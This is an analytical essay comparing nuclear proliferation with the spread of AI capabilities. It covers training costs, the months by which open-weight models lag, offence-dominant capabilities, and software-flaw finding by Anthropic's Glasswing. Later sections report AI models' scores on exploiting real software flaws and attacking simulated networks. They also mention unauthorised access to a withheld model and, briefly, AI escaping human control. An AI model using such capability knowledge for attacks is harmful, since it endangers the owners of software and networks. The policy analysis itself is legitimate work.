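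Lack of desire is hard to test as an explanation, because researchers can infer it from the fact that a state stopped pursuing the bomb. It also has to be explained too, since alliances, treaties and the threat of sanctions all work largely by making the bomb less attractive.

South Korea shows how an alliance can keep a state from building nuclear weapons. President Park Chung-hee began secret weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. In 1976, under American pressure, he canceled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. South Korea had less need for a bomb while the United States protected it, and pursuing one risked losing that protection. But Park had also tied the economy to foreign trade. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, argue that decisions to give up nuclear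 weapons since the 1970s have been closely associated with decisions to embrace the global economy. South Korea fits both explanations, so its case is not evidence for one over the other.

This kind of protection lasts only as long as allies believe in it. A workshop summary from CGSR (2025), a research centre at Livermore, warns that doubts about American resolve may soon lead one or more allies to build their own weapons, and that others could follow.

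The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. According to an essay excerpted by Bunk, a history website, the treaty was weak at first because verification was poor and many important countries stayed out, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

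The treaty's effect is hard to judge because states that do not want the bomb have the least reason to refuse to sign. An essay from CSIS, a Washington research centre, contrasts them with states that join reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to gain access to civilian technology, and then find that inspections and possible penalties make it harder to pursue a bomb. The treaty restrains only the reluctant members, but the two groups can look identical from outside.

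Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, which inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded by tightening export controls and giving the IAEA wider powers. Inspectors dismantled the programme, and the American-led forces that invaded in 2003 found that Iraq had not revived it. Intrusive inspections evidently worked much better than the earlier routine visits, although Iraq had also lost a war and was under heavy sanctions.

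Sanctions may have most of their effect before anyone imposes them. Taiwan relied on the United States for reactor fuel as well as protection, and it abandoned weapons-related work under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988. A civilian nuclear industry gives a state some of the technical means to build a bomb, but Miller (2022) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

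Threats of this kind work only if the government making them is willing to carry them out. Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls that the United States appeared to tolerate the nuclear programmes of Pakistan and Iraq in the 1980s, partly because officials wanted the two countries' help against the Soviet Union. Both programmes made considerable progress in that decade, and Pakistan got the bomb.

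Libya had a motive, at least for a time, and plenty of oil money, but it could not manage the programme. Kemp calls Libya the clearest case of a state held back by its own institutions, and Iraq a possible second. Montgomery cites research showing that personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Weak organisation may therefore have stopped some of the states that diplomacy was least likely to persuade.

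Supply was also tighter than it would have been in an open market. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons through the interaction of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the powers that stop sales. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to block one route to the bomb despite their rivalry. Gheorghe warns that the conditions for such cooperation may be eroding.

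### Military attack and Iran

Iran is the main current test of whether force can stop proliferation. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, and has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile as 440.9 kilograms, on 13 June 2025. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is.

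A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in June Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran to get inspectors back into the enrichment sites. *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that in July Grossi told Russian state media the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities. By late November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and in the preceding quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

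Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks, but says it will resume them when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In September, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that the debate was continuing in mid-November.

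The attacks therefore destroyed expensive plants, but the outside world also lost its knowledge of the material. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, judged that the war had set back Iran's programme and made Iran want a weapon more, Russia Matters reported. Both effects are plausible, and it is too early to know which will matter more. Other governments could conclude either that enrichment invites an attack or that a state needs to finish its bomb before its enemies strike.

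Bunn added that a warhead does not deter much until a state can deliver it and protect it from a first strike. Kincade had similarly argued in 1995 that building a prototype was getting easier while fielding a complete nuclear force was getting harder. This may be one reason so few new states pursued a first bomb even as it became easier to build, since the bomb alone would not have given them the security they wanted.

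### South Africa's decision to disarm

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. President F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's programme after taking office in 1989, and engineers dismantled all six bombs. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the weapons had existed. Kincade notes that South Africa also destroyed the plans for making the bombs.

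South Africa probably did not give up its bombs to save money, since it had already paid most of the programme's cost. The security threat had shrunk, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, which a secret arsenal made harder. Critics suspect that the white government did not want a government led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress to inherit the bombs. All of this happened within about four years, so the case fits almost every theory of nuclear restraint and cannot show which is right. It does show that a state can give up a capability it has acquired, at least when that capability consists of objects that engineers can take apart and inspectors can count.

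### Forecasts of twenty nuclear powers

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that nuclear weapons would soon spread widely.

| Year | Nuclear powers Kennedy feared | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | | 9 |

The figures for 1970 and 1975 include Israel, which probably had a weapon by 1967. The 1975 figure also includes India, which tested a device in 1974 but had no arsenal yet.

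Kennedy's pessimism was common. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that they were persistently wrong, mostly by being too pessimistic. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, criticises an assumption behind many of these forecasts, that the number of nuclear-armed actors tends to grow over time.

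Some of the pessimistic forecasts may have been wrong partly because they prompted action to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. China's 1964 nuclear test alarmed American officials, and Scheinman (2021) describes how the Johnson administration then turned from sharing nuclear weapons with European allies to negotiating a global treaty. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts can be reasonable even if it never comes true, but we cannot know how many nuclear powers there would have been without the response.

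More specific forecasts did better. In 1995 Kincade wrote that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea were commonly at the top of the list of states still seeking the bomb. North Korea is the only country, on or off that list, to have acquired one since. Analysts were much better at identifying which states wanted a bomb than at predicting how many would get one.

The spread of nuclear weapons really has slowed since 1975. Seven states acquired a nuclear capability in the thirty years to 1975, and three more (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) in the fifty-one years since. At the earlier rate, about twelve would have done so. If each acquisition were an independent event, chance would produce so large a drop only about once in 400 times. The twenty years without a new nuclear state since North Korea's first test are much weaker evidence of a slowdown, because a gap that long would occur about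 30% of the time at the average rate since 1975.

### The limits of nine successes and several dozen abstentions

Many countries could have built the bomb and did not. Even one such country would show that technical ability is not enough, and that a dangerous capability does not have to spread to everyone who can afford it. We can conclude this without knowing why any particular state held back.

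It is hard to tell which restraints mattered most because there are so few cases to compare. Six possible influences are security threats, alliances, treaty membership, exposure to sanctions, the quality of a state's institutions and its openness to trade. Even if each were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 64 ways. Only 31 states ever seriously considered the bomb, so most combinations have no example.

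Statistical studies have run into this difficulty. Solingen and Malnight discuss a 2016 reanalysis in which Mark Bell tested whether the factors in earlier studies could explain the pattern and predict cases left out of the data. He found that none did so consistently, and that there were more distinct explanations than cases. The factors could still be relevant, because some may matter only in combination or researchers may have measured them badly. The number of troops on a border, for instance, is a poor measure of how threatened a leader feels.

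The cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than the number of countries suggests. Pakistan wanted a bomb largely because of India, and the same treaty and the same two superpowers put pressure on dozens of states. Kaplow tested statistical models from one period on data from others and found that the factors behind proliferation have changed over time, so the decisions of the 1950s may be a poor guide to those of the 2020s.

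Detailed histories can sometimes do better than statistics, because records of what Park's government feared, or of which parts Libya could not make, can link a cause to a decision in a single country. They cannot show that the same cause would have the same effect elsewhere. They also cannot show which restraint governments could safely drop, because nearly every capable state that did not acquire the bomb was subject to several restraints at once.

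## Measurements of AI: costs at the top and the speed of diffusion

As with supercomputers, setting a performance record in AI costs more each year, while reaching any fixed level of performance costs less. Both trends are much faster in AI, and researchers can follow them as they happen instead of reconstructing them from a few past cases. But developers rarely publish what they spend, so most available figures are estimates, many from Epoch AI.

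### The price of a record and of staying near it

Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced models each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, counting energy and the share of the hardware's useful life that the training run takes up. In 2024 it found that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and calculated that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now gives a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year. That roughly fits two of its other estimates. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

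The cost of the largest training runs seems to have grown more slowly since GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run on record as of July 2026 at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, which is only a doubling each year. Secrecy may explain part of the apparent slowdown. In mid-2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, a July 2025 model that took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers may have trained larger models since then without disclosing how much computation they used.

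Belonging to the leading group costs far more than one training run. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The 2026 commitment is more than the Manhattan Project cost at today's prices.

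Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, which brings in revenue, so a newcomer could train a competitive model without matching all of it. But training budgets alone are well above the cost of the final run. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in a single year, around ten times the cost of one leading model.

### The largest clusters and their owners

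The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Colossus 2 has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100 chips, about a hundred times as many as Microsoft's Eagle. At $30,000 each, that many H100s would cost $45 billion. Newer chips provide perhaps three times as much computing capacity per dollar, so a rough guess for the chips alone is $15 billion, or 25 times the price of El Capitan. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

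Companies own these clusters, while El Capitan belongs to a government laboratory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of computation in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. It put OpenAI's total at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Google DeepMind's total is much less certain and could have been from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

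The leading group is smaller when measured by test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Anthropic took the lead in November with a score of 174, although it had been well behind OpenAI in computing power a year earlier. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and describes the market for open-weight models as far more crowded.

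Three to five companies are near the top, depending on the measure. Others might be able to join them, since most of the world's AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's estimates. A cloud company with enough chips would still need the staff and methods to use them well.

### Separating computation from better methods

How much the methods matter is the subject of the "Secret Sauce" study by Mertens and colleagues. They collected the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated each model's training computation as six times its number of weights times the number of tokens in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

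log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which accounts for scores near 0% or 100% having little room to move. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The company effect, or "secret sauce", measures how much better a developer's models score than those of small developers with the same computation in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model.

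Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent amount of computation. For example, the period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.69, so a developer in the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much computation (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same score. From the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, that is a factor of about 3.5 a year.

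That yearly rate is shaky, because all of the estimated gain came by the middle period. The company effects are larger and vary widely. DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its computation as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain the rise in the top score from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also used it to explain the fall in computation used for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

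| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Rise in the top score | Smaller models at about the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in computation was more than enough to explain the whole improvement. Below the frontier, the computation used to reach about the same score fell 50-fold, or close to 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared progress and companies' own methods made up for the 50-fold fall in roughly equal parts. Better methods therefore mattered most below the frontier, where they reduced the computation needed for old capabilities, and had much less effect on who held the record.

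The first result depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times as many as the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, the contribution of computation drops from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the gain. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose computation figures came from that source, and computation was still the main factor. The 50-fold fall is more doubtful. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one to imitate the original, and the figure appears to leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

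The study also excludes reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering and now dominate the frontier. With that caveat, multiplying the 3.5-fold yearly gain from shared methods by the 1.49-fold gain from chips suggests that the cost of training to a fixed capability falls about fivefold a year. For supercomputers, the price of a fixed speed fell by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year.

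### The price of using a fixed capability

Most people use AI models without training them, so the price of answers matters more to them than the cost of training. In January 2025 a reasoning model from OpenAI could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The example comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It reports that this price fell 13-fold a year on average. Other studies report much slower declines.

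| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given test score | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features | 3.3-fold (about 70%) |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold (about 40%) |

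The lower estimates describe the whole market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares the list prices of hundreds of models with a measure of their capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a similar comparison but gives more weight to heavily used models. In both studies, developers seldom cut the price of an existing model by much. They release a better one at a similar price, so buyers get more for their money only if they switch.

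Someone who wants one fixed capability, such as a student or a criminal, can choose the cheapest model that has it. Roodman and Bye's measure suits that case better, while Zhu's is a better guide to prices in general. Neither shows a constant rate of decline. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance fell 75-fold a year when that level was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Zhu's index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

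Cheaper tokens do not guarantee a cheaper result either. Zhu could not establish any fall in the capability-adjusted price of a completed task, though the study had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used. All four studies measure prices, which a developer can lower without lowering its costs if it sells at a loss to win customers.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first closed model to reach the best open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

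The lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it then fell another 29 days behind simply because time passed. An average over many days is therefore more informative. Epoch AI estimates that the lag on the ECI averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three months for 2023 to 2025.

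Even this average depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since the top score has been rising by 14 points a year.

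The measured lag also depends on the type of test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag on computer security than on the general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

Older comparisons differ more. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that used different tests, considers it the first open model to close the gap with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than a year old.

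Open models may lag further behind closed ones in real use than on public benchmarks, because developers can tune their models to those tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models, and the lag behind those models is longer than any of these figures.

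Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home. Epoch AI earlier estimated that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card lag the leading models by six to twelve months, which still seems about right given its newer scores. In February 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. Stored at four bits per weight, the model takes up less than 20 gigabytes and fits on an expensive gaming card. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 145 on the ECI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147, so the lag was at least ten months.

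### Why the formula predicts a longer wait

The lag formula, ln R / ln g, gives the time a follower needs to reproduce a capability independently. Two models in Epoch AI's data provide a test. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after using an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and it scored 150 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and a score of 148. R, the ratio between them, is 11.4. Because this compares operations instead of dollars, g should include better methods but not cheaper chips, so the figure to use is 3.5:

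lag = ln 11.4 / ln 3.5 = 2.43 / 1.25 = 1.9 years

The actual lag was less than six months, or about seven after allowing for Kimi's slightly lower score. For the formula to give a seven-month lag, methods would have to improve nearly 60-fold a year, which is close to the highest published estimate and far above most others.

Part of the mismatch comes from the inputs. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Grok 4 took almost eight times as much computation as GPT-5 but scored lower, so R depends heavily on which of them is treated as the leader. With Grok 4 as the leader, R would be 86 and the predicted lag 3.6 years. The value of g comes from models without long reasoning, and methods may have improved faster since. If Kimi's public test scores overstate its ability, the true lag was also longer than it appears.

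Copying, through distillation or by building on published weights, probably explains much of the rest. If copying cut Moonshot's computation to a fifth, as in the earlier distillation example, the predicted lag would be about eight months, but nobody outside the company knows the real fraction.

The data of Mertens and colleagues show the use of published models more clearly. For 770 of the models on their main leaderboard, they could trace the training data to just 211 base models. Many developers had evidently adapted a finished model, so they never paid for most of the computation behind their scores.

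Published weights matter even more to those who do not train models. Suppose a leader spends $300 million on a training run and a small company has $1 million, so R is 300. If training costs fall fivefold a year, the company must wait about three and a half years to train an equivalent model itself. Judging by the public tests, it can download one in three to six months and then pay only for the computers to run it. If developers stopped publishing weights, the company's wait would lengthen towards three and a half years, although theft and distillation might still shorten it.

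### Lags in four technologies

The lags in this table measure different things, so they cannot rank the four technologies by a single speed of diffusion.

| Technology | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | A machine takes first place on the TOP500 | The machine in last place is faster | 8 years for the 1993 record, more than 15 for the 2011 record |
| Medicines | The FDA approves Lipitor | The first American generic goes on sale | 15 years |
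| Nuclear weapons | The first American bomb, 1945 | Another state's first bomb | 4 years (Soviet Union) to 61 years (North Korea); most states never |
| AI, open-weight models | A closed model reaches a test score | An open-weight model matches it | 3 to 7 months on most public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AI, consumer hardware | A leading model reaches a test score | A model that fits on one gaming card matches it | About 6 to 12 months |

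The lag in the TOP500 list of supercomputers applies to well-funded organisations, while anyone with a gaming graphics card can run a small open-weight model. An open-weight model that catches up with a leading model has matched only its benchmark score, whereas a generic drug contains the same molecule as the original.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in capability when the leaders are improving quickly. The four-month lag on the ECI in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

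## Does older AI become harmless or stay dangerous?

Open-weight models trail the leading ones by only a few months on most public tests, so many people will soon be able to run what is now an advanced AI model. How dangerous that is depends on what the model can still do once newer ones exist. Supercomputers and nuclear weapons suggest opposite answers. A Cray-1 supercomputer from 1976 would give nobody an advantage today, because an ordinary phone is faster, but a nuclear bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy the centre of a city.

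### Relative and absolute capability

A working Cray-1 can do every calculation it could do in 1976, but it is no longer the fastest computer. Governments and companies paid for the fastest computers largely to get results that their rivals could not. Similarly, a capability is relative if the harm it can do depends on the gap between the attacker's level and the defender's, and absolute if the harm depends only on the attacker's level.

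Nothing invented since 1945 lets a city withstand a nuclear explosion. States with large arsenals protect themselves by threatening retaliation, but that deters only attackers who can be identified and who have something to lose. States usually fit that description better than small groups do.

Many capabilities fall between these extremes. A computer that was good enough to design the F-22 fighter can still design it, but the F-22 would now have to fight newer aircraft.

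Four questions help to place an AI capability on this scale:

1. Does the harm depend on how advanced the other side is?
2. Can defenders with better AI find an answer and put it in place in time?
3. What does the user need besides the model, such as materials, equipment or practical skill?
4. How many people can obtain it?

The number of people who hold a dangerous capability matters because a large enough group is likely to include someone who intends to misuse it, even if that intention is very rare. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe. With nine holders, the yearly risk is about 1 in 110,000. With a million holders acting independently, it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Nobody knows the real chances, but the example shows why a capability that nine governments have held for decades could be too dangerous to let anyone download.

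### Proliferation as the default

In *How powerful AIs get cheap*, Choussat argues that dangerous AI will spread unless governments intervene heavily. As training gets cheaper, more organisations can build a given model. Each one is another target for thieves, and a small company cannot protect its files as well as a government can.

Choussat's main example is an AI that gives expert advice in every science, including the parts of biology a weapon-maker would need. The essay uses an estimate that such a model would take about 10^35 operations to train, and assumes that each year a dollar buys about three times as much effective computation as the year before. On those figures, a leading company could afford to train the model in the early 2030s, and by the end of that decade training it would cost a few million dollars.

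These dates are very uncertain. The estimate is 200 million times the largest training run known in mid-2026, and Choussat treats it as a soft upper limit. A model may also become dangerous long before it matches experts in every science. Toner quotes a 2025 safety document in which OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If that was right, Choussat's calculation puts the danger too late.

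Choussat compares AI with cryptography because both are information that is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Researchers published RSA, a widely used encryption method, in the late 1970s, but ordinary people did not have computers fast enough to run it until the early 1990s.

As Choussat acknowledges, governments' loss of control did little harm because encryption chiefly helps defenders. Scrambling a message takes very little computation, while unscrambling it without the key can take more than anyone has. A cheap computer can therefore protect a secret from the richest government. If codebreaking had become easy instead, banks and governments would have been under constant attack. Cryptography is a good guide to how AI may spread, but not to whether the spread will be harmless, because no such mathematical advantage protects people from AI in general.

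### Better models and time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues see one reason for optimism in the fact that leading developers can use their better models to protect people, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models do. Even if all models reached the same performance ceiling, a large company could run more copies of its model and run them faster.

Pilz and colleagues do not expect this to work everywhere. Some capabilities are offence-dominant, meaning they make attack easier than defence even against a better-equipped defender. They warn that an excellent model of proteins might not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

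Toner puts more weight on the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Once a leading model can do something dangerous, governments and companies know roughly what criminals will be able to do later. Many of the preparations Toner suggests need no AI. They include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion, as a complement to limiting diffusion.

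Toner supports limited delays in spreading dangerous capabilities, because they lengthen the buffer, but opposes trying to keep those capabilities from everyone indefinitely. The approach could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made published models much better at hacking. Toner does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI that escapes human control.

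Both arguments depend on defences reaching the people who need them before attackers do. A large effort to repair software has been testing this since April 2026.

### Finding flaws in software

Programs contain flaws that attackers can use to steal data or take over a computer. Once the owner installs a fix, that flaw is useless to any attacker, however good the attacker's model. An old model's ability to find flaws therefore loses its value if a better model has found the same flaws first and they have been fixed.

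In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public but gave about 50 partners early access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

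Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws it has reported to these projects. The table compares its figures from May and November. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

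| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 99. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in total, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Running more copies of a leading model, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, would lengthen this queue, because people still have to check each finding and repair the code.

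Some of the reports in the backlog are false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He had analysed 34 by early November, and 19 of those were not security flaws, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic sends many unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, so volunteers have to rule out the false alarms instead of Anthropic.

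The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of Anthropic's own total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The public figures therefore understate what Glasswing has achieved, but they show how slow repairs can be when nobody is paid to make them.

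Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they own, because they don't have to wait for someone else to accept a report. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though these may have been easier flaws and Anthropic was promoting the product.

A patch protects only those who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had been using for spying. A month later, hackers published the agency's stolen attack tool. More than three months after the patch, other hackers used the tool in an attack called NotPetya, which Choussat says caused over $10 billion of damage. A published fix can also help attackers by revealing the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reports that hackers are using AI to exploit flaws much sooner after disclosure,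 so an old model may be useful to them even if it cannot find new flaws.

Under the industry's usual rules, a maintainer has 90 days to make a patch, and users then have about 45 days to install it before the details become public, which makes about four and a half months in total. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British government estimate that open-weight models trail the leaders in cyberattack skills by four to seven months. A repair that meets these deadlines would therefore just about be finished before open-weight models match the leaders' current skills, but one that waits years in a queue would not.

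Giving defenders early access can also shorten the buffer, because each new partner is another possible source of leaks. In April, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with less hacking skill

Moonshot has tried to publish an advanced model without one dangerous capability. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept material about general programming. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

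Moonshot also trained a similar version without these precautions and ran both on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unpublished version trained without the precautions | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, published version | 81.0% |
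| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The precautions doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This put it below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so by this measure Moonshot achieved its aim. But the published model still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, down from 57 points for the unpublished version. Most of the improvement in hacking apparently came from general skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

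Government tests also show a large improvement. When the American testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the later Kimi model was the first open-weight model to match an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three newer simulated networks.

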